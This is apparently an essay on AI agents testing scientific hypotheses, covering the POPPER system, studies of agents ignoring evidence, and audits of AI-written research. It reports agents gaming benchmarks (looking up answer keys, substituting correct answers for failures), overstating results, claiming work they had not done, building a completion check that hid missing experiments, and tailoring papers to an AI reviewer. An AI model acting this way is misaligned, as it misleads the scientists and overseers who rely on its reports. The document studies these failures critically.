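Held-out data protect a claim from a biased search, but someone still has to choose a test that could expose the error. If people must design and run every test, checking claims will stay much slower than proposing them. Several research groups have therefore tried to hand the testing to AI systems as well. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example, POPPER, named after the philosopher Karl Popper. The system ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model far behind today's, so its error rates are out of date, but later work builds on its method.

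### From a hypothesis to an e-value

POPPER starts with a hypothesis in ordinary language, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2" (Interleukin-2 is a protein that immune cells use as a signal). It then looks for support in existing data, which for hypotheses of this kind consisted of 22 tables with about 85 million records. It ran no laboratory experiments.

A design agent proposes a test and states the null hypothesis for that test, for example that the activity of ZAP70 is unrelated to that of other genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. The agent receives the layout of the data tables and the results of earlier tests, but not the data the new test will use, so it cannot choose a test because the result looks good.

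Another language model, the relevance checker, scores how strongly the test bears on the hypothesis, and POPPER discards tests with low scores. This step is meant to ensure that if ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2, the test's null hypothesis is also true. Without that link, a significant result could have another cause and would not be evidence about what ZAP70 does.

An execution agent then writes the code, chooses a statistical method and returns a p-value, p. POPPER converts this into an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true:

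e = κp^(κ−1)

Here κ is a constant between 0 and 1. If κ is 0.5, the e-value is 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 0.05 gives about 2.2 and a p-value of 1 gives 0.5.

POPPER multiplies the e-values of successive tests and stops when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the allowed false-positive rate. For a rate of 10%, the threshold is 10. Similarly, a gambler who starts with £1 and can place only fair bets has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever holding £10, however long they play. POPPER can therefore look at the results so far before deciding whether to run another test. Doing this with ordinary p-values would raise the false-positive rate.

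In exchange for this freedom, each test must meet a stricter standard. A single test would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less to reach the threshold. Three tests with p-values of 0.05 each would also be enough, since their e-values multiply to about 11.

### Four tests of ZAP70

The table reworks Huang and colleagues' ZAP70 example with κ = 0.5.

| What the test looked for | p-value | e-value | Running product |
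|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interactions between the ZAP70 protein and others in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation between the activity of ZAP70 and of pathway genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Genetic variants that affect both ZAP70 and the pathway in immune cells | None (the test failed) | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Links between rare variants in ZAP70 and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | About 31 |

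The published example gives no figures for the failed test, but the final product of 30.78 implies that the test counted as 0.5, the same as if its p-value had been 1. Without that test, the product would have been about 61. Both products are above 10, so POPPER would have accepted the hypothesis with or without the failed test.

The second result is weaker evidence than it looks because ZAP70 and many genes in the pathway are active mainly in immune cells. Their activity would rise and fall together across tissues even if ZAP70 had no effect on interleukin-2. A strict relevance checker would have rejected the test. When the design agent proposed the same kind of test for another gene, GRAP2, the system's checker scored it 0.8 out of 1, while noting that correlation does not prove causation.

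### How often POPPER was wrong

To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of each dataset, which removed any real relationships, and counted how often POPPER still accepted a hypothesis. The target false positive rate was 10%. They measured power on hypotheses supported by published research or a large genetic experiment.

| Version | False positives, six fields | False positives, interleukin-2 | Power, six fields | Power, interleukin-2 |
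|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 8% | 64% | 58% |
| Without the relevance checker | 13% | 34% | 61% | 90% |
| With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model | 23% | 78% | 84% | 84% |
| With o1, a reasoning model | 9% | 3% | 65% | 34% |

A third set of hypotheses, about another immune protein, gave similar results, with 30% false positives without the checker. Every version used the same e-value formula, but its guarantee holds only if the tests are relevant and the p-values are valid, and both depended on the language model. With Haiku, POPPER accepted 84% of the true interleukin-2 hypotheses and 78% of the false ones, so its acceptance had a Bayes factor of about 1.1 and was almost no evidence that a hypothesis was true. With Sonnet, the Bayes factor was about 7.

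Shuffling also makes false hypotheses easier to reject than they would be in real data, because it removes misleading correlations, such as those between genes active in the same cells, along with genuine ones. The 8% therefore covers errors due to chance and careless analysis, but not those due to misleading correlations. The rate could be much higher for false hypotheses in unshuffled data.

Nine computational biologists tested interleukin-2 hypotheses using the same data as POPPER. Their error rates did not differ significantly from POPPER's, and POPPER was almost ten times as fast. But each person tested only two hypotheses, for a total of nine true and nine false ones, so the comparison could have detected only a very large difference. For example, if the experts had detected five of the nine true hypotheses, the 95% confidence interval for their power would have run from about 21% to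 86%.

Huang and colleagues also had a language model sort 128 failed runs by cause. The most common was misinterpreting a p-value (36%), followed by choosing tests that could not settle the question (28%) and tests that did not follow from the hypothesis (17%). In one false positive, the plan was to check whether variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent checked only whether they affect the activity of RAB39A itself, in one type of white blood cell. The p-value was tiny, but the test did not measure any trait related to interleukin-2.

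Huang and colleagues warn against treating every accepted hypothesis as true. If only 2% of the hypotheses given to POPPER were true, about 13% of those it accepted would be true, based on the interleukin-2 figures. For a large batch, e-values allow a stricter rule. To keep the expected share of false claims below 10% when accepting 20 out of 1,000 hypotheses, each of the 20 needs an e-value of at least 1,000/(0.10 × 20), or 500. ZAP70's e-value of 31 is far below that threshold. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses e-values to control the expected share of false claims in a different task, where one AI model searches for patterns in another's behaviour.

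### Is POPPER Popperian?

POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, in this case that ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2, and counts success as support for the hypothesis it received. Karl Popper, after whom the system is named, thought researchers should try to refute the original hypothesis itself.

POPPER penalizes failed predictions lightly. The first ZAP70 test found no sign of the predicted interactions, which only halved the evidence. A later test with a p-value of 0.0625, which most journals would not count as significant, would have offset that loss. POPPER allowed at most five tests for each of these hypotheses, so a hypothesis could miss four predictions completely and still pass if the fifth test gave a p-value just under 0.00001. Such values are common in very large genetic datasets.

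This leniency is reasonable in one respect, since a gene can regulate interleukin-2 without its protein touching others in the pathway, and the table may lack the relevant interactions. But if a missing interaction hardly counts against the hypothesis, the test was not a serious attempt to refute it.

The final verdict has a related flaw. POPPER is instructed to answer "False" whenever the evidence falls short of the threshold, although "Not supported" would be accurate. At a power of 58%, it would answer "False" for 42% of the true hypotheses about interleukin-2.

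POPPER is closer to Mayo's account because it controls how often a false hypothesis passes, but its tests mostly concern statistical links, while the hypothesis is about what a gene does. A more Popperian system would state in advance which result the hypothesis rules out, then run an experiment likely to produce that result if the hypothesis were false. For example, it might predict that switching off ZAP70 in immune cells will cut interleukin-2 production by at least 30%, and drop the hypothesis if production stays the same.

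*ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adapts POPPER so that an agent must keep several rival explanations, each with predicted outcomes. The adapted version judges the next test by which of these explanations the test could refute. The agents work in an invented world where a theory they have learned begins to fail. When agents without the adapted POPPER had to find their own concepts, they gave up the theory's central assumption in 46% of episodes on average, but none of them proposed the hidden entity that a better theory needed. No system correctly predicted the outcome of a new intervention within the standard limit of 200 actions. The agents had found a problem with the theory, but not the good rival that Deutsch thinks a decisive test needs.

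### Can agents produce valid p-values?

Newer models still make statistical mistakes of the kind that undermined POPPER. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 425 hypotheses from economics, biology and medicine, each with a dataset but no instructions about which statistical test to use. On the 222 harder tasks, GPT-5.4 reached the right conclusion 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected from a coin toss. It reached the right conclusion with a reasonably accurate p-value only 31% of the time. On the easier tasks, the figures were 93% and 65%.

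In one task, a few extreme data points created a strong correlation between the number of mutations in a tumour and the tumour's purity. GPT-5.4 identified the extreme points but still used a method that is sensitive to them. A small model that the researchers trained on statistical problems used a more robust method and correctly found no significant link. The best version of that model scored 66% on the hard tasks, compared with 33% for GPT-5.4. Any error in such an agent's p-value carries over to the e-value calculated from it, and multiplying several e-values can compound the errors.

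A valid p-value can also come from a badly designed comparison. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds that AI scientists now routinely release their code and results, but that few check whether their own design could have shown the hypothesis to be false. It describes independent checks for confounding as "close to absent" in comparisons that agents design.

### What agents do with contrary evidence

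A good tester asks what the evidence would look like if the hypothesis were wrong. Bisht and colleagues argue that AI agents can answer this question when someone asks it but do not reliably ask it themselves. They point out that people do not ask it naturally either, and that scientists learn to do so through years of training.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) looked for this habit in the records of agents working on problems in eight areas, from running simulations to identifying the chemicals in an unknown solution. In 68% of the records examined, an agent gathered evidence but did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It revised its view after a refutation in 26%, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7%.

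The 26% is a share of all the records, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent, so it does not mean that the agents ignored three out of four refutations. Ignoring one result is also less serious when the task is to carry out a fixed procedure, and the rate of ignoring evidence was higher for such tasks (82%) than for those that required testing hypotheses (60%). Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models studied, labelled the steps. The other two were GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, so all three are now old. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* notes that it remained to be seen how agents built on reasoning models would do.

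In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, and did not have to interpret the agents' reasoning. They made altered copies of the data for 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity and other features of individual cells. One copy lacked the evidence for the correct answer, and in another the evidence pointed to a different answer.

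The Claude agents were 95% accurate with the original data but still 83% accurate with no data. When the data supported a different answer, they gave that answer in 61% of runs and kept the original one in 30%. They gave the correct answer and also responded to both the missing data and the changed evidence in only 41% of runs. In one run, the agent had to name the gene that identifies the cells lining blood vessels. It noticed that PECAM1 was missing from the dataset but answered PECAM1 anyway.

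Keeping the original answer can be reasonable, since a strong Bayesian prior should outweigh one odd result. A biologist who saw a dataset contradict a well-established fact might sensibly suspect the dataset. But most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently analyse the data, but their prior knowledge seems to have interfered.

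An AI agent has a serious weakness as a tester if it often gives the same answer even when the data point elsewhere. If an agent gives an answer 95% of the time when the data support it and 30% of the time when they point elsewhere, that answer has a Bayes factor of only about 3. The problem is likely to be worst for claims that agree with the existing literature, because the agent would have endorsed them without a test.

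AI systems also rarely suggest that an effect is absent. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* compared the hypotheses in published research with those that 26 language models proposed for the same puzzles. The human authors predicted no effect in only 0.8% of papers, but every model did so less often. In 90.6% of the papers where the human authors predicted no effect, none of the models did. An agent can still write a null hypothesis for a statistical test when its instructions require one, as POPPER's did. The gap matters more when an AI system chooses which possibilities to test.

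### Reanalysing published studies

AI agents do better when they check a specific claim someone else has made. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the papers and data for 180 studies and asked it to recalculate one main result from each. It produced a usable estimate for 169 of them, reached the same conclusion as the original study in 80% of those, and closely matched the published effect size in 24%.

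Human researchers had already reanalysed some of these studies. In the 82 that allowed a comparison, the AI reached the original conclusion in 95% of cases and the human analysts in 83%. Holtdirk and colleagues caution that this does not make the AI more accurate. The human analysts could choose their own methods, while the AI had access to the paper and may have followed the original analysis more closely. The AI's effect sizes correlated moderately with the published ones (0.46) but very weakly with those of the human analysts (0.11).

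The AI matched about as many effect sizes when it saw only the abstract, so it was not simply copying the papers' methods. Telling it to be supportive or critical also made little difference. Still, an excellent checker of mostly sound studies and a checker that agrees with whatever it reads would both show high agreement. Giving the AI some datasets that do not support the published claim would show which kind of checker it is. The AI reviewers that found up to 81% of planted errors in papers have passed a test of this kind, though their task was reviewing papers rather than reanalysing data.

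The task probably explains part of the difference from the weaker results above. Someone reproducing a study already has a claim, a dataset and a result to compare with, while someone testing a new hypothesis has to work out what would count against it. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, a co-author of the study of agents' records, told Science News that AI suits tasks "where we know exactly what we want".

### Requiring an attempt at refutation

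If agents do not look for contrary evidence by themselves, journals could require a search for it. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) proposes a "falsification-first standard" for claims that agents help to derive from existing data. Each claim would come with the best attempt to refute it, including alternative explanations and checks that should fail if the result is due to confounding, measurement error or an arbitrary choice of analysis. Authors would submit code that reviewers can run, and reviewers would use agents to try to refute the main claim.

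Their best argument is that AI agents reduce the time needed to try to refute a result. Scientists have always known they should try to refute their own results, but each extra check took time they could have spent on another paper. An agent can produce both an analysis and an attempted refutation in almost no time, so authors have less excuse for leaving the refutation attempt out.

When AI agents can easily run many checks, the results can make a claim look stronger or weaker than it is. An author's agent could run ten weak checks and report that the claim survived them all. Authors should therefore say, for each check, which result would have counted against the claim and how likely that result was if the claim were false. If a reviewer's agent runs 20 checks, a true claim may well fail one by chance, just as a useless drug may seem to work in one of 20 subgroups. A reviewer who reports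 one failed check should also report how many others the claim passed.

Fa and Culjak accept that reanalysis has limits. They criticise POPPER because its "experiments" were analyses of existing databases, and they want agents to design new experiments that can distinguish between rival explanations. In the ZAP70 example, analysing more correlations across tissues could not replace switching the gene off.

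### A log of changing beliefs

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, propose a different remedy, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. An agent must register each hypothesis with a prediction and a probability that it is true. The agent can change the probability only by attaching a piece of evidence with a written reason, and the software prevents it from deleting anything. The agent can call a hypothesis supported only if its probability is at least 0.8, and refuted only if it is at most 0.2.

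In trials on crystal structures, agents using the protocol revised their stated beliefs in both directions. Their belief in one hypothesis rose from 0.45 to 0.83 after two tests, and their belief in another fell from 0.50 to 0.14. An ordinary planning agent with the same model and tools spent 83% of its recorded research steps on tests and never explicitly updated a belief.

Outsiders can use the log to check the agent's updates. A rise from 0.45 to 0.83 multiplies the odds by about 6, so they can ask whether the two tests really had a combined Bayes factor of about 6. One worrying pattern in the log is that every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the agent may have given high probabilities only to good hypotheses, or may not have tested its favourites severely enough. Having the agent run the same tests on favoured and unfavoured hypotheses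 would help to tell these explanations apart.

But the agent chooses the probabilities itself and also certifies that its computational evidence is sound. A complete log of its stated reasons may not include its real ones, as the experiments on invented explanations showed. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest automatic checks where possible, or a separate AI auditor to review the evidence.

### Testers that share the proposer's mistakes

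A separate auditor helps only if it does not make the same mistakes as the system it audits. Fa and Culjak suggest using the same agent as author and critic. A fresh run of the agent can catch slips, such as a bug in the code, because it may not repeat them. It is much less likely to catch an error that comes from something false the model has learned.

Suppose that 10% of an AI scientist's false claims come from errors in the model that also make it pass those claims every time it tests them. Passing then has a Bayes factor of at most 10 in favor of a claim, however many times the same model repeats the test.

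The danger is greater than the tester's usual error rate suggests, because the proposer chooses which claims get tested. A model may be wrong about only 1 gene in 100, but it will tend to propose hypotheses about the genes where its mistaken beliefs make an effect seem likely. A tester built on the same model could therefore do well on other people's hypotheses and badly on its own. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* similarly warns that agreement between an AI generator and an AI judge may reflect shared assumptions instead of shared standards. In that study, both AI judges that compared novelty rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, but human experts' ratings did not support this.

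Using a model from another company should help, but companies train their models on much of the same literature. In Zhang and Li's experiment, agents built on OpenAI's models resisted reversed evidence about as often as Claude agents did. AI judges from both companies also preferred runs that ignored the reversed evidence. The judges' failure had a simpler cause than shared training literature, because they were marking against the original answer. Both did much better when instructed to reward answers that followed the data.

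A tester's independence therefore depends on the information it has as well as on who built it. Hiding the gene names did more to make agents follow the data than choosing any particular model did. A laboratory could do the same with a new hypothesis by labelling two groups A and B and not telling the testing agent which one should respond better to the drug. Medical researchers blind the people who assess patients for the same reason. New experimental data also help because a cell's response does not depend on the model's assumptions, although a model with wrong assumptions may still choose an uninformative experiment.

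A laboratory can also measure how independent a tester is of the AI scientist. It could collect false claims that the AI scientist has made, mix them with false claims from other sources, and see what share of each the tester accepts. If the tester accepts a larger share of the AI scientist's false claims, the two probably share some of the same errors, and the laboratory should use that higher rate when it judges the AI scientist's next claim.

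## How AI-made findings fared when others checked them

Readers often have to judge a claim before anyone has tested it, and they can look at its source, its explanation and the quality of the paper. Several groups have now checked AI-made findings closely enough to give some idea of how well each of these predicts that a claim will pass later tests.

### Three kinds of check

Someone who doubted the imaginary claim about the gene variant could recalculate the response rates from the same patients' records. They could also repeat the trial with new patients at the same hospital, or try the drug in another country or at a different dose.

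| Check | What changes | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a number | At most the code | Invented figures and faulty calculations | Patterns that arose by chance |
| Repeating an experiment | The data | Patterns that arose by chance | Design faults that the repeat shares |
| Testing a claim in new conditions | The data and the circumstances | Effects that exist only in the original setting | Failures in conditions nobody has tried |

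Rerunning a study's original code is the weakest way to reproduce a number, because any mistake in the code will recur. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) instead gave AI agents a study's original data and a description of its methods, but not its code or results, and had them write the analysis themselves. Matching numbers make a coding error less likely, but this check, like the audit of Kosmos's CDO1 claim, would not detect a pattern that arose by chance.

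### ScientistTwo's audits

ScientistTwo, an AI scientist from Google, takes a machine learning problem from a published paper and tries to invent a method that beats the published one. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report in *ScientistTwo* that the system succeeded on 86 of 107 problems, with a median improvement of 7.7%.

Nam and colleagues, who built the system, also audited its papers on one group of problems, using four checks from an earlier Google project. One check compares each reported score with the result of "a completely independent re-run of the submitted code", in the words of Google Research's *Science One Framework*. The table gives the results with and without agents that look for and correct errors before the audit.

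| Check | Without correcting agents | With correcting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Papers whose scores came out the same on a re-run | 50 of 50 | 49 of 49 |
| Papers whose code broke the rules of the task | 1 of 50 | 0 of 49 |
| References that did not exist | 19 of 1,840 | 0 of 1,814 |
| Papers that described their code accurately | 39 of 50 | 49 of 49 |

Without the correcting agents, every score was reproducible, but 11 of the 50 papers described a method that differed from the code. A reader reusing one of those methods might have implemented the wrong method. The agents fixed this by rewriting the descriptions to match the code, which is good practice. But the system had already searched for the errors the audit covers, so a perfect score is weak evidence about other kinds of error.

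The audit does not test for selection effects. ScientistTwo tries a series of ideas, drops the ones that do badly, adjusts the promising ones and picks the winner by its results on the full benchmark. The paper then reports results from the same benchmark. Suppose 20 ideas are all as good as the published method, and random variation in each score has a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring idea will score about 1.9 points too high on average, and re-running its code with the same settings will give the same inflated score.

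Luck is unlikely to explain ScientistTwo's largest gains, but it could explain some of the small ones. Testing on held-out data would help show which of them are due to luck. Nam and colleagues report that one of the methods, a forecasting tool called DynaSpec-RAG, also worked on unfamiliar datasets without retraining.

Good reviews cannot replace such a test. ScientistTwo revises its papers in response to an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer. In a set of 49 papers, the first round of revision raised the share accepted by both ScholarPeer and a second AI reviewer that the system had not used. Another round raised ScholarPeer's acceptance rate from 80% to 94%, while the second reviewer's fell from 73% to 69%. The extra revision seems to have tailored the papers to ScholarPeer without improving them.

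Torres (2026), in *No. 027*, points out that the AI system ScientistTwo was evaluated mainly by AI reviewers. Nine human reviewers also read 33 of its papers and rated them about equal overall to accepted human papers. They could judge the reasoning and the choice of experiments, but nobody can tell from a finished paper how much of a gain came from picking the best of many attempts.

### Reading the paper and running the code

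An experiment with 936 AI agents allows a more direct comparison between reading a paper and running its code. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the preprint site alphaXiv led the study, *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Maier (2026) describes in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed one another's work.

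Some agents recalculated headline findings from the saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. This check could have caught a misreported number, but not a fault in the experiment that produced the files. For example, one agent had reported an accuracy of 91.7% before it discovered that the benchmark's answers had leaked into its experiment. Recalculating the result from the original files would have confirmed that figure. Without the leak, the accuracy was 64.6%, which was not statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

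The agent checked its paper after the editor of the group's journal, another agent, warned it. The editor had read the code behind three submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

The journal's usual referees read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, in which the authors stated the limitation. An objection was therefore barely evidence that the flaw was still there, with a Bayes factor of only about 1.1.

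The referees' criticisms were more useful as suggestions for tests. A guest editor turned 276 of them into programs and ran them on the original data. Tests of the criticisms that the referees had called major overturned the paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, compared with 24 of 120 for the minor ones. The referees evidently had some sense of which problems mattered, but the editor had to run the code to find out which objections were right.

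Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the AI agents produced rigorous research but still needed human guidance. The evidence for rigour is weaker than the article suggests. Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar papers by people, and scored the agents' papers about 2 points higher out of 10 on experimental rigour. But the models read only the papers' text. In a separate check of AI judges that read only text, all 21 versions failed a simple test involving papers with scrambled words. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from one laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results.

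Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was no effect. A negative result may rule out only a large effect, as in the water plant example. Recalculating the p-value would not expose this mistake, because the error is in the conclusion drawn from a correct p-value.

### When experts know the question well

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers by human researchers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have found the answers online. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work. They were unusually well qualified to do so because they had spent months on the same questions.

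The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible ideas, close to those of the human researchers, but dismissed them after trying them on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up. They then presented the results as real findings. The authors judged that the choice of data was unprincipled and the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

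Re-running the agents' code would not have revealed either problem. However, Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the papers as conference submissions and did not repeat the experiments, so they could have missed a hidden bug. They also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. They acknowledge this possible bias but consider the papers clearly poor. Two papers is also a very small sample, although repeating one task with GPT-5.6 Sol led to nearly all the same failures.

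Here the AI reviewers did predict the experts' verdict. The agents submitted their drafts for AI review dozens of times and were never accepted, and the reviews raised many of the problems the experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. A bad review from an AI may therefore be more informative than a good one, at least for papers whose faults are visible in the text.

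The research group Epoch AI measured AI agents' findings against a training method that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agents had to invent a method that worked as well. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement.

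The agents' write-ups overstated these results, a problem noted in the article's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Comparing the agents' methods with a much better human one exposed the exaggeration. A reader with only an agent's write-up could have reproduced a small improvement and still believed the method was an important advance. The test used a single human method for comparison, so it does not show how the agents would do on other problems.

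### Open research problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a broader range of problems. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed follow-up studies to 15 papers, in subjects from plasma physics to quantum computing, and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents attempted every study, with no time limit.

None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. In 90 papers, the text did not match the code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the agent's own records, and 68 papers claimed work the agent had not done. A paper failed if it broke even one rule, so some of the 114 may have had only a minor fault.

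Here, the agent that wrote a paper did help predict whether it would pass the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra's papers passed in 11 of 15 cases, GPT-5.6 Sol's in 6 and Claude Opus 5.5's in 4. All 90 papers from the other six agents failed. But GPT-6 Astra was also the grader, so it may have missed faults in its own papers that another model would have detected. Even its papers never met the scientists' full standard for a successful study.

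Knowing which model did the work helps much less when the task changes. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the code for ScientistTwo, whose papers all described their code accurately after correction. In the study by Lee and colleagues, all 15 of the papers by Claude Opus 4.8 had a mismatch between text and code. The same model produced the two papers that experts rejected in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. The tasks, the software around the model and the strictness of the checkers all differed, so a useful track record has to cover the whole system on similar work.

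Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 attempts. In 58 of them, the agent accepted a limited check as evidence that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of mathematical function at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that all the experiments were complete, but based the check on the faulty schedule. The program reported that 41 of 41 runs had finished, although four of the planned experiments had never started. This was the opposite of a severe test, because the check would have passed however many experiments were missing from the schedule.

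### A result that did not carry over

One of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts shows how a result can be reproducible but fail in new conditions. The agent developed a method that beat the existing one on an 80/20 split of the data, and anyone who re-ran that comparison would probably see the same improvement. But the new method did worse than the old one when the agent fitted it to the full dataset, and also did worse on all three of the other materials in the task.

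The agent recognised these failures and made them the focus of its paper. If it had reported only the 80/20 comparison, a reviewer could have run the code, reproduced the published number exactly and approved the paper. A scientist who then used the method on another material would have got better results from the old method. Rerunning the code could have caught a false number, but it would not have tested whether the new method's advantage carried over to other materials.

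### GPT-4's drug pairs

Testing claims about biology requires experiments on living cells as well as code. In an early example, Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues asked GPT-4 for pairs of existing drugs that might work together against breast cancer cells (*Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, 2025). The researchers, who had not made GPT-4, tested all 12 proposed pairs on one line of breast cancer cells and one line of non-cancerous breast cells.

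Each pair of drugs has a synergy score, which is positive if the two together had more effect than the better one alone. The table lists every pair with a positive score in the cancer cells.

| Drugs | Synergy score | Retested as a pair in the second round? |
|---|---|---|
| Itraconazole and atenolol | 4.83 | No |
| Simvastatin and disulfiram | 3.29 | Yes, still positive |
| Dipyridamole and mebendazole | 2.49 | Yes, still positive |
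| Doxorubicin and cyclophosphamide (an approved treatment, for comparison) | 1.02 | No |
| Furosemide and mebendazole | 0.72 | No |
| Disulfiram and hydroxychloroquine | 0.60 | Yes, still positive |

Three of the 12 pairs scored higher than the approved treatment, but they would not necessarily treat cancer better. The score measures only what combining the drugs adds, and doxorubicin was already potent alone, so its partner had less to add.

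The researchers then showed GPT-4 the results and asked for more ideas. Three of its four new pairs had positive scores. The team also retested three of the old pairs, and all three stayed positive, which makes a fluke in the first round less likely. However, the team did not retest the pair with the highest score.

GPT-4 also chose the comparison drugs, and Abdel-Rehim and colleagues admit that choosing these themselves might have been wiser. Only two of the comparison pairs were drugs that should have had no effect. That is too few to show how often arbitrary pairs would score positively, so it is hard to say how surprising GPT-4's successes were. The same difficulty applies to the leukaemia drugs that Google's Co-Scientist proposed. The GPT-4 experiments also could not show whether a pair would work in other breast cancers, let alone in a patient.

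GPT-4's explanations were little help in predicting which pairs would succeed, because it supplied a mechanism for all 12, including the seven that did not get a positive score. A pharmacologist could have rejected some of the mechanisms at once. One relied on cimetidine reducing stomach acid, and another on acarbose depriving the cells of glucose, which it does in the body by slowing digestion. Both effects require a digestive system, which cells in a dish lack, and both pairs failed.

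Furosemide and mebendazole had a slightly positive score, even though GPT-4's explanation relied on how furosemide makes the kidneys retain less sodium. If all three explanations count as bad, one of the three pairs with bad explanations had a positive score, compared with four of the other nine. Examining the explanations carefully may have helped, but 12 pairs are too few to tell.

### A pattern around a known enzyme

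The discovery that Anthropic announced in September 2026 has gone through fewer tests. About 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours and picked out a set of genes in viruses that infect bacteria. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), the agents found a repeating pattern around a known enzyme, not an entirely new sequence. Anthropic said that nobody had described this pattern before.

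The announcement makes several claims that need different evidence. Anyone with the database can check whether the repeats are there. Specialists who know the literature have to judge whether the repeats are new, and some of the criticism concerned earlier work. Only laboratory experiments can show whether the system does anything. Torres notes that human scientists did all the biochemical work and had not yet determined what the system does.

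The comparison with CRISPR is the most exciting part of the announcement, but it is also the least tested. CRISPR changed medicine because scientists worked out what it does and learned to control it. A similar pattern of repeats does not show that this system has a similar use. In a widely shared post, one biologist objected that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. A severe test would start with a specific prediction about the system's function, for example that removing it will make the virus worse at infecting certain bacteria.

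Anthropic built the agents, employed the scientists who did the follow-up and decided what to announce, so its announcement can't show how often the system's leads are worth following. To measure that, Anthropic would have to count every lead its scientists tested, including those that failed. Anthropic's role doesn't make the finding itself doubtful, because whether the pattern is in the database doesn't depend on who reported it.

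### Cases chosen by the makers

The makers of AI scientists have often chosen which results to present. For the workshop papers by The AI Scientist, they picked the ideas and then the best paper on each. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) criticises earlier demonstrations for such selection and reports every run of a new system after its development, so readers can see the success rate. All five runs produced a paper, though AI reviewers judged the papers to be only at or near workshop standard.

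*Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet* also reports failures. Its authors gave their system four research ideas, and three failed. The fourth led to a paper that Agents4Science 2025, a conference for research by AI systems, accepted after a review and a code audit. The authors had chosen the ideas and toned down exaggerated claims in the draft. The models had sometimes reported success when an experiment had plainly failed. Someone who read only the accepted paper would have had a much better impression of the system than its makers did.

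The conference's audits could be wrong too. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* on another submission listed the use of GPT-5 as an inconsistency because "this model doesn't exist", although OpenAI had released it in August 2025. That mistake was easy to correct, but a similar one about an obscure method might go unnoticed.

Selection was less of a problem in some other cases. Nam and colleagues chose the 107 problems for ScientistTwo but also reported the 21 failures, and Abdel-Rehim and colleagues tested every pair from GPT-4's first list. Kirgis and colleagues, Epoch AI, and Lee and colleagues had not built the models they tested, and they reported far less favorable results than ScientistTwo's makers did.

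The difference may come from the tasks as much as from who chose them. ScientistTwo had to improve a published method, and a benchmark showed whether it had succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question, and they failed at that step.

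## Machine-checked proofs: passing a test without an explanation

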